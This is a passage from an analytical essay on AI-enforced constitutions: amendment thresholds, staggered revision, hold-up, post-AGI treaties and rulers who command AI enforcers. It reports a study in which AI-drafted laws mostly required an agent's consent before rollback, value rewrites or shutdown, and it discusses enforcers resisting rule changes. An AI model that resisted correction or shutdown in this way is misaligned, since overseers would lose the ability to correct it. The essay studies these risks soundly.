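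Jefferson's method of setting the date would fail differently, because it depends on how long people live. If medicine ended ageing, the method would give a far longer term, even though people would be learning faster than ever.

### A growing bloc and a steady majority

Suppose AI enforces a constitution that 75 percent of voters can rewrite at the start. The threshold falls by one point a year to a floor of 55 percent. A ruling bloc begins with 45 percent support and gains a point a year, perhaps because it controls the AI advisers. After t years it has 45 + t percent of the vote and needs 75 − t percent, so it succeeds when:

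45 + t = 75 − t, which gives t = 15

In a separate run of the same schedule there is no such bloc, but reformers have the steady support of 60 percent of voters.

| Year | Falling threshold | Ruling bloc (first run) | Reformers (second run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| 5 | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| 15 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| 30 | 55% | 75% | 60% |

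Both groups can rewrite the constitution in year 15. Under a fixed threshold of 75 percent, the bloc would wait until year 30 and the reformers would never succeed. The falling threshold therefore ends a deadlock in the reformers' run and brings capture forward by fifteen years in the bloc's. Nothing in the year 15 vote distinguishes the two groups, since each has 60 percent.

The bloc could also use its victory to end the schedule. If it set a new fixed threshold of 90 percent, it could still block any change after its support fell to just over 10 percent. A drafter might accept several blocked reforms to prevent one such capture, because reformers who lose a vote can try again, while voters might never be able to undo the capture.

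### Testing the repairs

One possible repair is to require two votes with an election between them. If the votes are four years apart, the second takes place in year 19, when the threshold is 56 percent. The bloc then has 64 percent and the reformers have 60, so both still succeed. The delay would stop a bloc that reached 60 percent in year 15 and then lost two points a year, because it would have 52 percent at the second vote. Requiring two votes guards against a temporary surge in support, much as Polkadot's confirmation period does, but not against a group that keeps growing.

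Drafters could also stagger the dates so that nobody can rewrite everything at once. Suppose the constitution has five parts, which come up for revision in years 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26, and then in the same order every twenty years. The bloc and the reformers would each fail in years 10 and 14 but succeed with the next three parts. Neither could finish until the first two parts came up again, in years 30 and 34. Staggering therefore delays both complete capture and complete reform by nineteen years.

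The order matters too. If the part that comes up for renegotiation in year 18 covers elections or command of the AI enforcers, the bloc can use it to win the rest. Putting that part last would protect it for longest, but it would also make reformers wait longest to fix any bad election rules.

Another repair is to let powers expire but keep protections permanent. An AI police force's power to detain people might expire every four years unless voters renewed it, while the right to a trial would have no end date and would take 75 percent of the vote to change. The bloc would have 49 percent in year 4, too little to renew the power alone, but by year 8 it would have 53 percent, which would be enough. Requiring two thirds for renewal would keep the bloc from renewing the power alone until year 24, but it would also let a minority block powers that the public needed.

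AI enforcement could make expiry dates more effective than they have been for American and European surveillance powers, because software that checks whether it is still authorized could stop on the day its authority ends. But some powers protect the public, such as a power to inspect the government's AI systems, and a ruling bloc would be glad to see that one expire.

The last repair is to lower the threshold only for changes that spread power, while changes that concentrate power would always need 75 percent. Reformers who wanted to give more people a say could then succeed in year 15, but the bloc would have to wait until year 30. In this example, no other repair helps the reformers without also helping the bloc. It depends on someone correctly judging whether each proposal spreads or concentrates power.

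### Who classifies a change

A ruling bloc would have strong reasons to present its proposals as spreading power. Moving command of the AI police from one president to fifty governors spreads power, unless one party chooses all the governors. Giving votes to AI systems widens the electorate, but it concentrates power if a single company controls those systems.

Aarne and Petrie run into the same difficulty with rules on AI chips, since it is hard to state precisely what future rules may do. One option they discuss is a "ratchet" that lets later rules only loosen restrictions, which would stop a ruling group from gradually tightening its control over everyone's chips. However, the country with the most chips might gain most from looser limits, so loosening them could also concentrate power.

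Classification is easier when a rule contains a number. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) discusses AI agents that run buildings, and treats the difficulty of amending each rule as a design choice. A tenant's agent might be free to relax the agreed temperature range by up to one degree, but changing that limit would take a harder procedure. A verifier independent of all the agents checks that they follow the rules, and must give reasons and allow appeals. The concentration of political power is harder to measure than temperature, but a duty to give reasons would at least make a false classification easier to challenge.

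Judges could classify proposals, but the bloc might appoint them. An alternative is to restart the original AI and give several copies the arguments in different orders, a method described in *AGI and Lock-in*. This classifier would have no career to protect and would apply the same standard in year 30 as in year 1. But if the drafters thought of power as offices and votes, an AI still using their thirty-year-old idea of power might miss that it had moved to the owners of data centres.

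Someone would therefore need the power to update the classifier, and the bloc would try to do so first. The safest default is to treat every doubtful proposal as one that concentrates power, and to require 75 percent support for any change to the classifier. Under that default, some genuine reforms would never pass, including any reform of the classifier that only 60 percent supported.

### The price of consent

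Even when everyone can see that a rule is out of date, the people who benefit from it may demand payment for giving it up. Economists call this hold-up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that the first contract sets the terms on which people bargain over the next one.

Suppose a treaty gives one country half of a shared data centre. Years later, its partners find that cutting that share would gain them $30 billion and cost the country $10 billion. If the old terms continue until everyone agrees to change them, the country can demand anything between $10 billion and $30 billion for its consent. If its share instead drops automatically on an agreed date, its partners need not pay it anything. The default on expiry determines who pays whom, so a group that writes the first rules will want a default that favours itself.

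The AI enforcers might also have to agree, since an AI trained to uphold one set of rules could resist a change to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people might have to give a powerful enough system some incentive to accept new goals. The incentive needed would depend on the system's original goals. An AI whose goal is to preserve a particular law loses everything if voters repeal that law, while one whose goal is to carry out valid votes loses nothing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also think that an AI that is uncertain what people want may welcome correction, because it can learn from it.

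*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines laws that AI agents drafted in 40 sessions, 35 of which produced rules requiring consent to modification. Some would have required an agent's consent before anyone restored it to an earlier version, rewrote its values or shut it down. Most of the consent rules closely followed human law on personal data and medical treatment, so they are weak evidence that the agents would resist modification in practice. But if legislators adopted such clauses for AI enforcers, the enforcers could obstruct any change to the rules they enforce. None of the clauses addressed whether consent given before a rewrite would still bind the rewritten system.

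### Renegotiation between unequal rivals

A fixed date can also hurt the weaker party to an agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage from AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would control one. If each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each.

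Suppose the agreement expires after one country has become 95 percent likely to win. By the same calculation, the gamble is worth 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300 units, to the stronger country, so it would refuse another even split. The weaker country would accept as little as two units. If both countries anticipated the expiry date, they might start racing to be the stronger one by then, and the agreement could collapse early.

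Permanent terms would protect the weaker country better if something could enforce them. But countries may refuse to sign them when they know little about the future. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks the review may have made the treaty possible.

One compromise would keep each side's basic share permanent and reopen only the other terms. The sides could also agree that the old terms continue if talks fail, which would remove much of the reason to race. But that default would keep any mistakes in the original agreement for as long as one side benefited from them.

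### If the ruler controls the enforcers

The most serious objection to all these designs is that no procedure binds a ruler who controls the enforcers. A president who cancels an election today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI soldiers obey only the president, nobody else has to agree. The end date, the threshold and the classifier are then software that the president can delete, as Ethereum Classic deleted the difficulty bomb.

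Kolt (2026) expects in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents could make legal doctrine both more brittle and more malleable. A constitution under such a president could be both, because citizens could not change it while the president could change it at will.

One reply is that control comes in degrees, so a president might be able to give the enforcers lawful orders but not retrain them. Forethought describes an AI-controlled force that rival powers would build together and that would be bound to uphold their agreement even against its makers. A human world police force strong enough to do this would itself be worth capturing. Forethought argues that designers could in principle make the motives of AI enforcers tamper-proof and easy to verify, but nobody has tested this at anything near the scale needed.

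Inspection can catch some tampering with such a system, but not all of it. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished chips. That gives a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single one. Altering the chips for a whole army would therefore be risky. But stealing a powerful AI model might take only one altered chip, and a ruler with a stolen model could try to build a separate force.

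The best reason for a future ruler to accept enforcers that might one day refuse an order is that most governments do not know who will be strongest. In the example of the United States and China, each would give up its chance of total control in return for a secure half. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. Once one side is confident of winning, it no longer has this reason to compromise, so the parties would have to install the enforcers before then.

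AI enforcers would need to resist every ruler's attempt to retrain them and still accept new rules from a valid vote. If their designers defined a valid vote incorrectly, the enforcers might reject a vote to correct that definition.
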